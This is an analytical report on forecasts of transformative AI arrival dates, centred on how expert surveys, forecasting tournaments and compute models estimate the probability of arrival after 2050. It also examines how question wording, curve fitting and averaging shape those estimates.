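# How likely is transformative AI to arrive after 2050? Surveys, forecasting platforms and models compared

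## What a probability "after 2050" contains

Transformative artificial intelligence (TAI) is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People have been forecasting something like it for half a century. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a survey from the early 1970s in which the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take for computers to show intelligence at an adult human level. Later forecasts have come from surveys, forecasting tournaments, online platforms and mathematical models, and their results differ widely.

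In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy on shorter-run questions, left about 80% of their probability for after 2050. The Direct Approach model, which the research institute Epoch AI released in May 2023, left about 30% in its first version and leaves about 15% in its current one. Part of this gap is disagreement about the future, and part arises because the tournament and the model estimate different events by different methods. Comparing the figures therefore requires knowing what each one contains.

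This report compares estimates of the after-2050 probability, which is the probability that the event in question has not happened by the end of 2050. It matters most to people considering work whose benefits take a long time to arrive. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord lists founding a research field, completing a PhD and rising through the ranks of a government among the projects whose value depends on how much time is left.

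### Reading the curve

A full forecast of a date is a cumulative distribution, a curve that gives for each year the probability that the event has happened by then. The curve can only rise or stay level, since anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. The median is the year in which it reaches 50%. The lower quartile is the year in which it reaches 25%, the upper quartile the year in which it reaches 75%. Writing F(2050) for the height of the curve at the end of 2050,

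after-2050 probability = 1 − F(2050).

Few forecasters give a full probability distribution over arrival dates. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by the research group AI Impacts, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how analysts turn such answers into a single curve by fitting a continuous distribution to each person's points and then combining the distributions. A published probability for 2050 may therefore be one that no respondent gave.

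Headlines usually include only the median, which gives very little information about the late part of the curve. For example, a steep forecast and a flat one can have the same median but different probabilities of arrival after 2050.

| Probability that the event has happened by the end of | Steep forecast | Flat forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 35% |
| 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| 2050 | 90% | 60% |
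| 2100 | 99% | 80% |

Two forecasts, one steep and one flat, both have a median of 2040. The steep one leaves 10% after 2050 and the flat one 40%. If transformative AI has not arrived by 2040 and the forecasts are not revised, the steep one implies an 80% chance of arrival in the following ten years (40 of the 50 points that remain), and the flat one 20%. These figures correspond to hazard rates, the chance of arrival in a given year if it has not happened before, of about 15% and 2% a year. The flat forecast also gives a higher probability to arrival by 2030, so a large share after 2050 can reflect uncertainty in both directions rather than doubt about the near term.

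If a forecast's upper quartile is later than 2050, more than 25% of its probability lies after 2050, and if its median is later than 2050, more than half does. Linear interpolation between the points in the table puts the upper quartile in 2046 for the steep forecast and in about 2088 for the flat one.

Real forecasts show the same thing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and is one of the best-known proponents of early arrival, has a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Yet according to the same Forethought essay, his 90% point is after 2050, and he gives a 24% probability to arrival after January 2037. His probability for after 2050 must therefore be between 10% and 24%. Ord's median, for a somewhat different threshold, is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

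"Median" also has a second meaning. A group's median forecast is often the middle answer among its members. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, asking each person for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 2040, while the mean was 2081 because respondents could pick any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers raised the average. Neither number is the median of a single probability curve. Groups can also share a median 50% year but differ on the 90% year. The members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence who replied and the field's most-cited authors both had a median 50% year of 2050, but their median 90% years were 2093 and 2070, respectively.

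### Late, very late and never

A probability of "after 2050" combines the probabilities of arrival between 2051 and 2100, arrival after 2100, and no arrival at all. Someone planning a forty-year career may care mostly about the first. Someone who doubts that transformative AI is possible would put most of their probability on the last.

Separating arrival between 2051 and 2100 from later arrival or none requires a probability for 2100 as well as for 2050. The XPT has both. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports superforecaster medians of 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, which leaves 54 points for 2051 to 2100 and 25 for "after 2100 or never". (These are differences between group medians, so individual superforecasters may not hold this exact view.) For the May 2023 version of the Direct Approach model with Epoch's default inputs, Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some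 Direct Approach model inputs* gives 70% by 2050 and 80% by 2100, which leaves 10 points for 2051 to 2100 and 20 for after 2100 or never. On this reading, about two-thirds of the superforecasters' post-2050 probability falls by 2100, compared with one-third of the model's.

Neither source separates "after 2100" from "never", and hardly any source does. Müller and Bostrom offered a "never" option beside the list of years. Two respondents (1.2%) chose it for the year of a 10% chance, seven (4.1%) for the 50% year and 28 (16.5%) for the 90% year. Choosing it for the 90% year means that the respondent puts the chance of "never" above 10%, though they may still expect such a machine to be built. The published averages exclude all the "never" answers, so they are earlier than they would be if those answers counted. If all 170 participants answered the 90% question and the 28 "never" answers counted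 as the latest dates, the median would move from the middle of the remaining 142 answers to about 60% of the way through them.

Another result from the same questionnaire suggests that people's opinions on "never" are not very settled. When asked which research approaches might contribute most to such machines, 17.8% of respondents chose the option that no method will ever contribute. If they all meant that literally, they should also have ticked "never" for even a 10% chance, but only two people did.

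Some older polls offered "never" as an answer. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 123 participants voted on the earliest date by which machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty (41%) chose "more than 50 years" and another fifty chose "never". These figures are shares of people, not probabilities, and many of those who voted "never" might have allowed a fair chance of being wrong if asked.

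*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports the 2023 ESPAI, fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points. A gamma curve always approaches 100% eventually, so it leaves no probability for "never". If a researcher privately gives 15% to "never", the fit treats that 15% as the probability of a very late date. This may matter little for the after-2050 probability, which includes both very late and never, but splitting that probability into "after 2100" and "never" would be meaningless.

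### Forecasts with a condition attached

Many forecasters first estimate how likely the event is to happen at all, then when it will happen if it does. The second estimate is conditional on the event happening, so a reader who overlooks the condition will get the probability of arrival after 2050 wrong.

A hypothetical forecaster gives transformative AI a 90% chance of ever arriving and, if it does arrive, a median year of 2040 and an upper quartile of 2055. A straight line between 50% in 2040 and 75% in 2055 puts her probability of arrival by 2050 at about 67%, given that it arrives at all. Multiplying by the 90% chance of arrival gives 60%. The remaining 40% is her after-2050 probability, of which 10 points are "never" and 30 are late arrival.

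Reading the 67% as her whole view would give a 33% probability for after 2050. It would also give the wrong median. Her unconditional curve reaches 50% around 2043, when the conditional curve is at 50/90, or about 56%. The error grows with a forecaster's doubt that the event will ever happen. Someone with the same conditional dates but only a 45% chance of the event ever happening has an after-2050 probability of 70% and no median year, though "median 2040, if it happens" still describes their view accurately.

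Drawing a straight line between two points tends to overstate the probability of arrival after 2050 a little. Cumulative probability curves usually flatten after the median, and a flattening curve lies above the straight line between two of its points.

A real forecast of this form comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the XPT, started in 2025. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that before 2100 most panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here meant a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Assuming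 this happens, the experts' median year was 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore 80% times 50%, or 40%, which leaves roughly 60% for later or never.

Graphs can also include conditions that are easy to miss. Until January 2024, the graphs on the page of Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* scaled the distribution of arrival years to add up to 100% within this century, which assumes that TAI arrives by 2100. The page now gives 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100, so the after-2050 probability is 15%. With the old scaling, it would be about 7%.

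### What has to happen, and what must not

None of this arithmetic helps if two curves describe different events. The events that forecasters have used fall into six families.

- In the ESPAI, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- The same survey has a question on full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people.
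- One XPT question set a checklist of tests for a single AI system: a two-hour Turing test against judges who try to expose it, questions from many fields, interview-level programming problems, and learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play.
- Other questions depend on a verdict by judges, such as the majority of LEAP panelists or, in the XPT question behind the 80% above, the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirming that AGI exists.
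- A growth threshold replaces any description of the machine with an economic statistic, for instance a year in which the world's real GDP exceeds 115% of its highest level in any earlier year.
- Models such as the Direct Approach count TAI as having arrived once the computation available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, exceeds an estimate of what such a system needs.

Labels are a poor guide to which family a forecast belongs to. Müller and Bostrom also wrote "high-level machine intelligence", but they meant a machine that can do *most* human professions at least as well as a *typical* human, a much lower bar than every task. "AGI" is looser still. Ord mentions a February 2026 *Nature* article arguing that current frontier systems already qualify, and anyone who accepts that must put the probability of AGI arriving after 2050 at zero.

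*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, orders the possible forecasting targets by stage: a capability exists somewhere, companies put it into widely used products, and society measurably changes. Questions about tasks, occupations and tests mostly concern the first stage, while those about growth thresholds mostly concern the last. Forecasts of when enough computation will be available concern an earlier point than any of these, since somebody then has to train the system. The gaps between stages could move a forecast from before 2050 to after it. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption. With a similar lag, a capability reached in 2035 would not show up in growth figures until after 2050. Sarma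 and colleagues doubt that the lag will be as long for AI, because software spreads over existing networks and capable AI might speed up its own deployment.

Finally, some forecasts assume that no major disruption occurs. Müller and Bostrom, and Grace and colleagues in their HLMI question, told respondents to assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". The FAOL question did not include this instruction. A world war or a pandemic that wrecked research would clearly count, but it is less clear whether a deliberate international halt to AI development would, and respondents may have interpreted the phrase differently. The Direct Approach model implicitly makes a similar assumption, because it extends past trends in spending, hardware and algorithms and its equations have no term for a war or a ban.

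Assuming that science continues undisturbed makes the after-2050 probability too low for the actual world. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of arrival by 2050 under that assumption, and a 10% chance of a disruption severe enough to rule out arrival by then. Her overall probability of arrival by 2050 is 54%, and the after-2050 probability rises from 40% to 46%.

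## Every task or every occupation: surveys of AI researchers

The two main questions in surveys of AI researchers ask when machines will be able to do every task (HLMI) and when they will be able to do every occupation (FAOL). In the most recent large survey, researchers who answered about occupations put roughly twice as much probability after 2050 as those who answered about tasks, although the two definitions look almost identical.

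### The poll of 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom asked about most professions, a lower bar than every task or every occupation. They wrote to 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied. The groups were participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI in Oxford, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field.

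| Group | Replies | Median 50% year | Median 90% year | After-2050 probability (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 2080 | 45–48% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 2065 | 26–34% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 2093 | 50% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 2075 | 32–39% |

The last column depends on how the probability changes between the 50% year and the 90% year, which the respondents did not specify. The higher figure in each range assumes a straight line between the two points. The lower figure assumes a constant hazard rate, so the probability that the milestone has not been reached falls by the same fraction every year. For the whole sample, that probability falls from 50% in 2040 to 10% in 2075. With a constant hazard rate, it is 32% in 2050.

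The pooled median of 2040 depends heavily on the AGI conferences, which supplied 42% of the replies. People who attend them probably think AGI is more achievable than most of their colleagues do. The most-cited authors are a better guide to established opinion at the time, though only 29 replied. They put half their probability after 2050. All these figures exclude the "never" answers.

### Four rounds of the same questionnaire

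AI Impacts set a harder target in ESPAI, where HLMI covers every task rather than most professions. It told respondents to ignore aspects of a task for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury. It also told them to consider whether such machines are feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopts them (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023).

The FAOL question came at the end of a series about occupations and had the same emphasis on feasibility. For both questions, AI Impacts fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The dates below are the years in which the averaged curves reach 50%.

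The 2016 survey went to researchers who had published at the previous year's NIPS and ICML, the two leading machine-learning conferences. Of 1,634 people contacted, 352 answered. Their combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on this survey, also reports that respondents from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those from North America in 74. At a constant hazard rate, these forecasts imply a 46% and a 73% chance, respectively, that HLMI arrives after 2050.

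On the averaged curve, the chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) reached 10% after about 20 years and 50% after about 122, or 2138. The median answers to the same question were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 for 50% and 200 for 90%. Someone with those views would put more than 90% of the probability after 2050, since they would not reach 10% until 2066. The averaged curve has about 82% after 2050, because a minority of respondents expected early automation and raised the early part of the curve.

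The 2022 survey drew 738 responses, 17% of the NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML authors whom AI Impacts contacted. AI Impacts originally reported the survey's HLMI forecast as 37 years away, in 2059, and the press still repeats that date. When Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 surveys, they put the 2022 forecast at 2060 and so reported a shift of 13 years. Both dates come from the same 2022 answers, so the extra year probably comes from refitting or rounding. It changes the probability of HLMI arriving after 2050 by less than one percentage point. The FAOL forecast was 2164, later than in the 2016 survey.

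In October 2023, AI Impacts widened the survey to authors from six venues (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR) and received 2,778 responses. The combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), based on 1,714 people's answers, was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labor (FAOL), it was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

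AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2098. The expected wait for HLMI had therefore fallen from 45 years to 18 over eight years of surveys.

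### What the curves leave after 2050

The constant-hazard assumption lets us convert these 50% years into rough probabilities of arrival after 2050. In the 2023 round, HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving within 24 years, so the probability that it has not yet arrived halves every 24 years. By 2050, 27 years after the survey, that probability is 46%.

Assuming a constant hazard rate for each curve, the 50% dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL imply 10% dates of 2027 and 2037, which match those published in the 2023 round. The constant-rate estimates also agree with the published curves at 2050, which leave a little under half of the probability after that year for HLMI and about 80% for FAOL.

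| Round | Respondents | HLMI 50% year | HLMI after 2050 (derived) | FAOL 50% year | FAOL after 2050 (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 59% | 2138 | 82% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 59–60% | 2164 | 87% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 46% | 2116 | 82% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 37% | 2098 | 78% |

The 37% for the latest round is probably a little low, and the true value may be nearer 40%. An average of many people's curves flattens after its median, because people who expect early arrival have put most of their probability before that point, and most of the remaining probability comes from sceptics. This does not affect the FAOL figures, since 2050 comes well before any of the FAOL medians.

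The probability that HLMI arrives after 2050 did not change between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The median forecast moved two years earlier, but six years had also passed without HLMI, and the two effects cancelled out. In 2016, the median forecast was 45 years away and 2050 was 34 years away. In 2022, they were 37 and 28 years away, so the ratio was still about 0.76. The probability then fell by about 22 percentage points in the two and a half years after the 2022 survey, a period that began a few months before the release of ChatGPT.

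The median FAOL date can be a misleading guide to the chance of arrival after 2050. Between 2022 and 2024, the year in which FAOL reaches 50% probability moved 66 years earlier, nearly four times as far as the same year for HLMI, but the probability of FAOL arriving after 2050 fell by only 9 percentage points. The FAOL curve rises slowly, so a small change in its slope moves the 50% year a long way.

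The FAOL medians are also partly extrapolations. Some respondents gave probabilities for a few fixed years, all within the next half century, so their curves around 2116 or 2164 come entirely from the gamma fit. Because 2050 is within the range they considered, their answers are better evidence about the probability of FAOL by 2050 than about the year in which it reaches 50%.

### Who answered, and who did not

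For the 2024 round, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The response rate has fallen with every round, from 21% in 2016 to 17%, about 15% and then about 10%.

A low response rate biases the result only if the people who respond have different views from those who do not. Grace and colleagues checked for signs of this in the 2023 round and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes bias from observable characteristics, such as workplace or citation count, less likely. But researchers who find the subject interesting, and who may expect more from AI, could still have been more willing to respond. Sarma and colleagues list this kind of selection among the limitations of expert surveys.

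The 2024 paper points to a bias that probably runs in the other direction. Frontier AI companies have been publishing less at the venues that supplied the sample, so their researchers are probably under-represented. If those researchers expect faster progress than academics do, the after-2050 figures are too high. The effect is probably modest, though. Suppose frontier researchers should make up an extra tenth of the sample, and would put only 10% of their probability for HLMI after 2050, compared with 37% for everyone else. Because the survey averages people's curves, adding them would lower the HLMI figure by less than three percentage points.

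The age of the answers may matter more. Researchers gave them in December 2024, 21 months before publication, and the HLMI median had moved five years in the 14 months before that. The answers don't reflect anything researchers have learned from the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. Researchers' current after-2050 probability could easily be well below 37%, but the survey cannot show how far below.

### Why the gap is a puzzle

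In the 2024 round, researchers expected full automation of labor to come 56 years after machines that can do every task. The gap was 77 years in 2016, about 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. AI Impacts wrote of the 2023 results that the two questions had received very different answers "as always".

An occupation is either a collection of tasks or one large task. A surgeon examines patients, plans operations, cuts, sews and talks to families. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do each of these and also combine them, since combining them is itself a task. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) therefore seems to imply full automation of labor (FAOL).

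The exact definitions make the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts harder to explain. HLMI requires machines that can do the work, while FAOL requires only that such machines could be built, which sounds like a slightly earlier stage. "Every task" also includes at least as much work as every occupation, since many tasks belong to no one's occupation. On a literal reading, FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, and its probability by 2050 should be at least as high. In the 2023 round, however, that probability was about 18% for FAOL and 54% for HLMI.

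Sarma and colleagues also cite the 69-year gap as evidence that the framing of a question matters. But they define HLMI as Müller and Bostrom do, to cover only most professions. Under that definition, a long delay before "all labor" could be explained by the last few professions being very hard to automate. That explanation doesn't work with AI Impacts' actual wording.

### Proposed explanations

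Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. They raise several possibilities in the 2023 paper, and the 2024 paper again suggests that differences in the definitions and in how the questions are asked may contribute.

One difference is that only the HLMI question assumes science continues without major disruption. Researchers who think a war or another catastrophe could stop progress would rightly give FAOL a lower probability. But to explain the whole gap between 54% for HLMI by 2050 and 18% for FAOL, they would have to believe there is a two-thirds chance of a disruption severe enough to prevent FAOL by then. A 10% chance would reduce 54% only to about 49%.

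The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before answering about FAOL, respondents estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable and estimated a date for it, so they had a hard case in mind when they reached the question about all occupations. Full automation cannot come before that occupation is automatable, so a consistent respondent would give the same date or a later one. People answering the HLMI question did none of this, and may have answered from a general impression of how fast AI is improving.

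The 2016 answers fit this account. Respondents expected the automation of AI research, their own occupation, to take well over the 45 years they gave for HLMI. If people expect their own job to be automated later than a machine can do every task, they are probably not thinking of that job when they read "every task". Omitting the questions about specific occupations for a random half of respondents would test this explanation directly.

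Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, suggested a related reason in the Future of Life Institute interview *Katja Grace on the Largest Survey of AI Researchers*. The phrase "all tasks" may make people think of small tasks, while occupations make them think of big, complicated ones. A researcher might expect machines to beat people soon at writing a function, reading a scan or drafting a letter, but doubt that they could run a hospital ward for a year. Taken literally, "every task" includes running the ward, but few people read a questionnaire that carefully. This explanation also makes the HLMI dates hard to interpret. If some respondents were thinking only of short tasks, their dates are too early for the event as AI Impacts defined it.

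Based on their experience testing the questions, Grace and colleagues think two further misreadings are possible. Respondents may have included physical work when thinking about occupations but not when thinking about tasks, because the name "high-level machine intelligence" suggests mental work, while the list of occupations starts with truck drivers and surgeons. Someone who expects robots to lag several decades behind software would then give two very different dates without contradicting themselves.

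The other misreading is to treat FAOL as a question about adoption, although the survey told respondents to think about feasibility. Replacing workers throughout the economy would take longer than building the machines. But even a 40-year lag, as in the slowest case of factory electrification, would leave 16 of the 56 years unexplained.

The two sets of questions also offered different spans of years to respondents who gave probabilities for fixed dates. People tend to spread their answers over whatever range they see, so a longer span can produce a later curve. This effect probably explains at most a small part of the 56-year gap, because the spans differ by far less than 56 years. Whether respondents are given fixed dates or fixed probabilities has a much larger effect on the results of both questions, as the next section explains.

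None of these explanations is both large enough and well enough tested to settle the matter. The most plausible account combines two of them: that the sequence of occupations made respondents consider hard cases, and that many of those cases involved physical work. If so, the FAOL answers are better estimates for the literal event than the HLMI answers, because respondents had thought about what "everything" includes. But listing hard cases may also make people overestimate how long the whole process will take, because they think of the obstacles in each case and overlook general progress that would remove many of them at once.

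### Are the answers incoherent?

A harsher interpretation is that AI researchers have no stable opinion about any of this, and that their answers are whatever a particular wording prompts. The podcast interviewer raised a version of this with Grace, asking what such a large discrepancy implies about the respondents. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz found what looked like contradictions elsewhere in the 2023 answers. Many respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, yet their reported concern about various AI scenarios seemed too low to match.

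In 2016, AI Impacts asked most participants about HLMI and a smaller, separate group about FAOL. In 2023, only 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents contributed to the HLMI curve. The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts therefore does not show that any one researcher holds contradictory views. But if the questions were assigned at random, the two groups should hold the same opinions on average, so a typical researcher asked about HLMI would have given a much later date if asked about FAOL instead.

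Grace and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They call the difference a framing effect insofar as the two questions refer to the same event, and they note that AI researchers are not known to be especially skilled at forecasting. But they argue that educated guesses are all anyone has about such events, and that the guesses of people who work in the field are worth knowing. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025, Grace argued that people had underrated the survey's methods because of misunderstandings, and accepted that the terse description of the 2022 round may have been partly responsible.

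Her defence is stronger for changes over time than for the level of the forecasts. AI Impacts has kept the questions nearly identical, so any bias from the wording should affect every round similarly. Both after-2050 probabilities have fallen since 2022, which is real evidence that researchers now expect both milestones sooner, although the wider sample from 2023 onwards may account for some of the change.

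The level of the forecasts is much less certain. In the 2024 round, the probability of arrival after 2050 is 37% when the question is about tasks and 78% when it is about occupations, a bigger difference than any change between rounds. Most headlines use only the task question (HLMI), which gives the lower number, without arguing that it is the better measure. Adamczewski combines the two questions into one estimate. A simple average, which is cruder than his method, gives a probability of arrival after 2050 of about 64% for the 2023 round and about 57% for the 2024 round. Those averages are a fair summary for a reader who thinks the two questions describe one event and has no reason to trust either wording more.

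## How the form of the question and the averaging change a survey's answer

The probability a survey gives for arrival after 2050 depends partly on how researchers ask for dates and how they combine thousands of answers into one curve. Either choice can change the result by as much as opinion changed between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI. In December 2024, Adamczewski reanalyzed the raw answers from the 2023 round to see how much each choice matters.

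### Two ways to ask for a date

ESPAI asks about dates in two forms. In the fixed-years form, respondents give the probability that the milestone will have arrived by each of three dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years from now. In the fixed-probabilities form, they give the number of years until the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Each respondent gets one form at random and keeps it throughout the survey, to avoid confusion. Because the assignment is random, any large difference between the two halves' answers comes from the form.

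The median answers in 2023 differed a great deal.

| Event | Form | Median answers | After-2050 probability (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Fixed years | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 | 63% |
| HLMI | Fixed probabilities | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 41% |
| FAOL | Fixed years | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 | 96% |
| FAOL | Fixed probabilities | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 93% |

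The last column comes from drawing straight lines between the median answers. In the fixed-years form, the probability of HLMI rises from 30% at 20 years to 50% at 40 years, so it is 37% at 27 years (the end of 2050). That leaves a 63% chance that HLMI has not arrived by then. In the fixed-probabilities form, it rises from 50% at 20 years to 90% at 50 years, so it is 59% at 27 years, which leaves 41%.

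Linear interpolation probably understates the difference. With a constant hazard rate between the points, the two forms put 62% and 34% of the probability after 2050. Grace and colleagues found a similar split. People who answered in the fixed-years form gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years, while those who answered in the other form gave the same chance within 17 years. At a constant hazard rate, those figures put 58% and 33% of the probability after 2050. The form of the question alone therefore shifts the probability by roughly 20 to 30 percentage points.

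The combined HLMI forecast moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, which is less than the 17-year gap between the two forms of the question. The shift still looks real, because even the form that produced later forecasts gave 34 years, compared with 37 years for both forms combined in 2022.

For FAOL, the form of the question hardly matters at 2050, because the median respondent in either half thought the event very unlikely by then. It matters more for later dates: fifty years after the survey, the fixed-years median is 10%, while the fixed-probabilities line has reached about 23%.

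The same difference appears with much narrower milestones. In Adamczewski's example, the automation of retail sales work, people who answered in the fixed-years form gave a median probability of 50% that this would be feasible by 2043, while among people asked to name the 50% year, 2043 was a late answer, at the 85th percentile. The fixed-years form also produced later forecasts in every round that Grace and colleagues compare (2016, 2022 and 2023).

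Why this happens is less clear. People may prefer to enter small round numbers. In the fixed-probabilities form, "10" or "20" is a number of years and makes the forecast early, while in the fixed-years form it is a percentage and makes the forecast late. Another possible reason is that the fixed-probabilities form requires a year for a 90% chance, even from researchers who doubt that machines will ever do everything. In the fixed-years form, those researchers can stop at 50% for the last date. Both explanations are guesses, and both could be true.

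It is also not obvious which form gives better forecasts. The survey's shorter-term questions could help answer this. The 2023 round asked about 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry and fine-tuning a language model, and respondents collectively gave all but six at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Half of the respondents answered in each form, so comparing their answers with what happens would show which form gave closer forecasts for these tasks. This would be weaker evidence about 2050, since a form that works well for forecasting laundry folding five years ahead might still mislead about all human work 27 years ahead.

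### From three points to a curve

Half the respondents give probabilities and the other half give years, so analysts must fit a full curve to each person's answers before they can average them. AI Impacts fits gamma curves, which have two adjustable numbers, one for the shape and one for the scale. That is enough to pass a curve through two points, but each respondent gives three, so the curve usually misses at least one of them.

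Which point it misses depends on how the analyst scores a bad fit. AI Impacts chose the curve with the smallest sum of squared errors,

Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the respondent's probability for a given year and qᵢ is the curve's probability for the same year. This rule penalises a miss of ten percentage points equally wherever it occurs. But moving from 50% to 60% is a modest change of mind, while moving from 90% to almost 100% removes nearly all of someone's doubt.

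Adamczewski found that when a gamma curve couldn't closely fit all three of a respondent's points, it tended to match two well and miss the third. When the respondent had named years for 10%, 50% and 90%, the missed point was always the 10% or the 90% one. One respondent gave a 90% chance of a milestone within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, reducing the chance of a longer wait from 10% to 0.02%. He estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

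He recommends scoring the fit with the log loss instead:

−Σ [pᵢ log qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − qᵢ)].

This measure is smallest when the curve matches the respondent's probabilities, and it rises steeply when the curve treats something as nearly certain and the respondent does not. For the person above, it penalises a curve that gives 99.98% instead of 90% about 26 times as heavily as one that gives 60% instead of 50%, while squared errors penalise the two about equally. His own preferred method avoids the problem by using more flexible curves that pass through all three points.

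Neither the new scoring rule nor the flexible curves changed the result much when he averaged thousands of curves, and he says he does not fully understand why, given how lopsided some of the individual errors were. The most likely reason is that most of the original fits were acceptable. Curve fitting is also less of a concern for the after-2050 probability, at least for HLMI, because 2050 falls between dates included in the fixed-years form, which leaves little room for error in the curve at that point.

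### Averaging the curves

The published FAOL curve gives about an 82% chance of arrival after 2050, but the median respondent gives more than 90% under either form of the question. Curve fitting has little effect, so most of the difference must come from the next step, averaging.

For each year, AI Impacts takes the mean of respondents' probabilities that the event will have happened. The fixed-years answers on FAOL show the effect of using the mean without any curve fitting. The median respondent gave 2% within 20 years and 10% within 50, while the mean answers were 12% and 25%. Linear interpolation gives 4% by 2050 for the median and 15% for the mean. A minority who gave much higher probabilities raises the mean. The respondent at the 85th percentile gave 30% within 20 years and 60% within 50.

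Three hypothetical respondents show the general pattern. One expects the event soon, one doubts it will come this century, and one is in between.

| Probability by the end of | Early | Middle | Late | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 55% | 5% | 0% | 20% | 5% |
| 2050 | 95% | 50% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 2100 | 100% | 90% | 20% | 70% | 90% |

For 2030, the early respondent alone lifts the mean to 20%, while the median stays at the middle respondent's 5%. For 2100, the late respondent pulls the mean down to 70%, while the median is 90%. The mean therefore puts more probability on very early and very late dates than the median does. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he plotted, from truck driving to HLMI.

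Using the median instead of the mean can raise or lower the after-2050 probability, depending on where 2050 falls on the curve. In the invented example, the mean and the median cross at 2050, so the choice makes no difference. For FAOL, 2050 comes early on the curve, where the mean is well above the median, so switching to the median raises the after-2050 probability. For an event that most people expected by 2035, the switch would lower it.

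Both the mean and the median are reasonable choices. Taking the mean is equivalent to adopting the forecast of a respondent picked at random. That makes sense if any of them might turn out to be right, because disagreement among experts is then a reason for the reader to be uncertain too. Taking the median makes sense if the extreme answers are mostly careless, and some of them surely are. In the fixed-probabilities form, the mean number of years until FAOL had a 50% chance was about 784,000, which a few enormous entries must have produced. Such entries make an average of the years useless, but they distort an average of probabilities much less, since nobody can go below 0%.

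Some forecasting researchers recommend a third method, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme forecasts more influence. If two people give 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric method's result falls to 1.0%. Adamczewski could not apply this method directly because, for almost any year, many respondents' curves are at 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the result zero.

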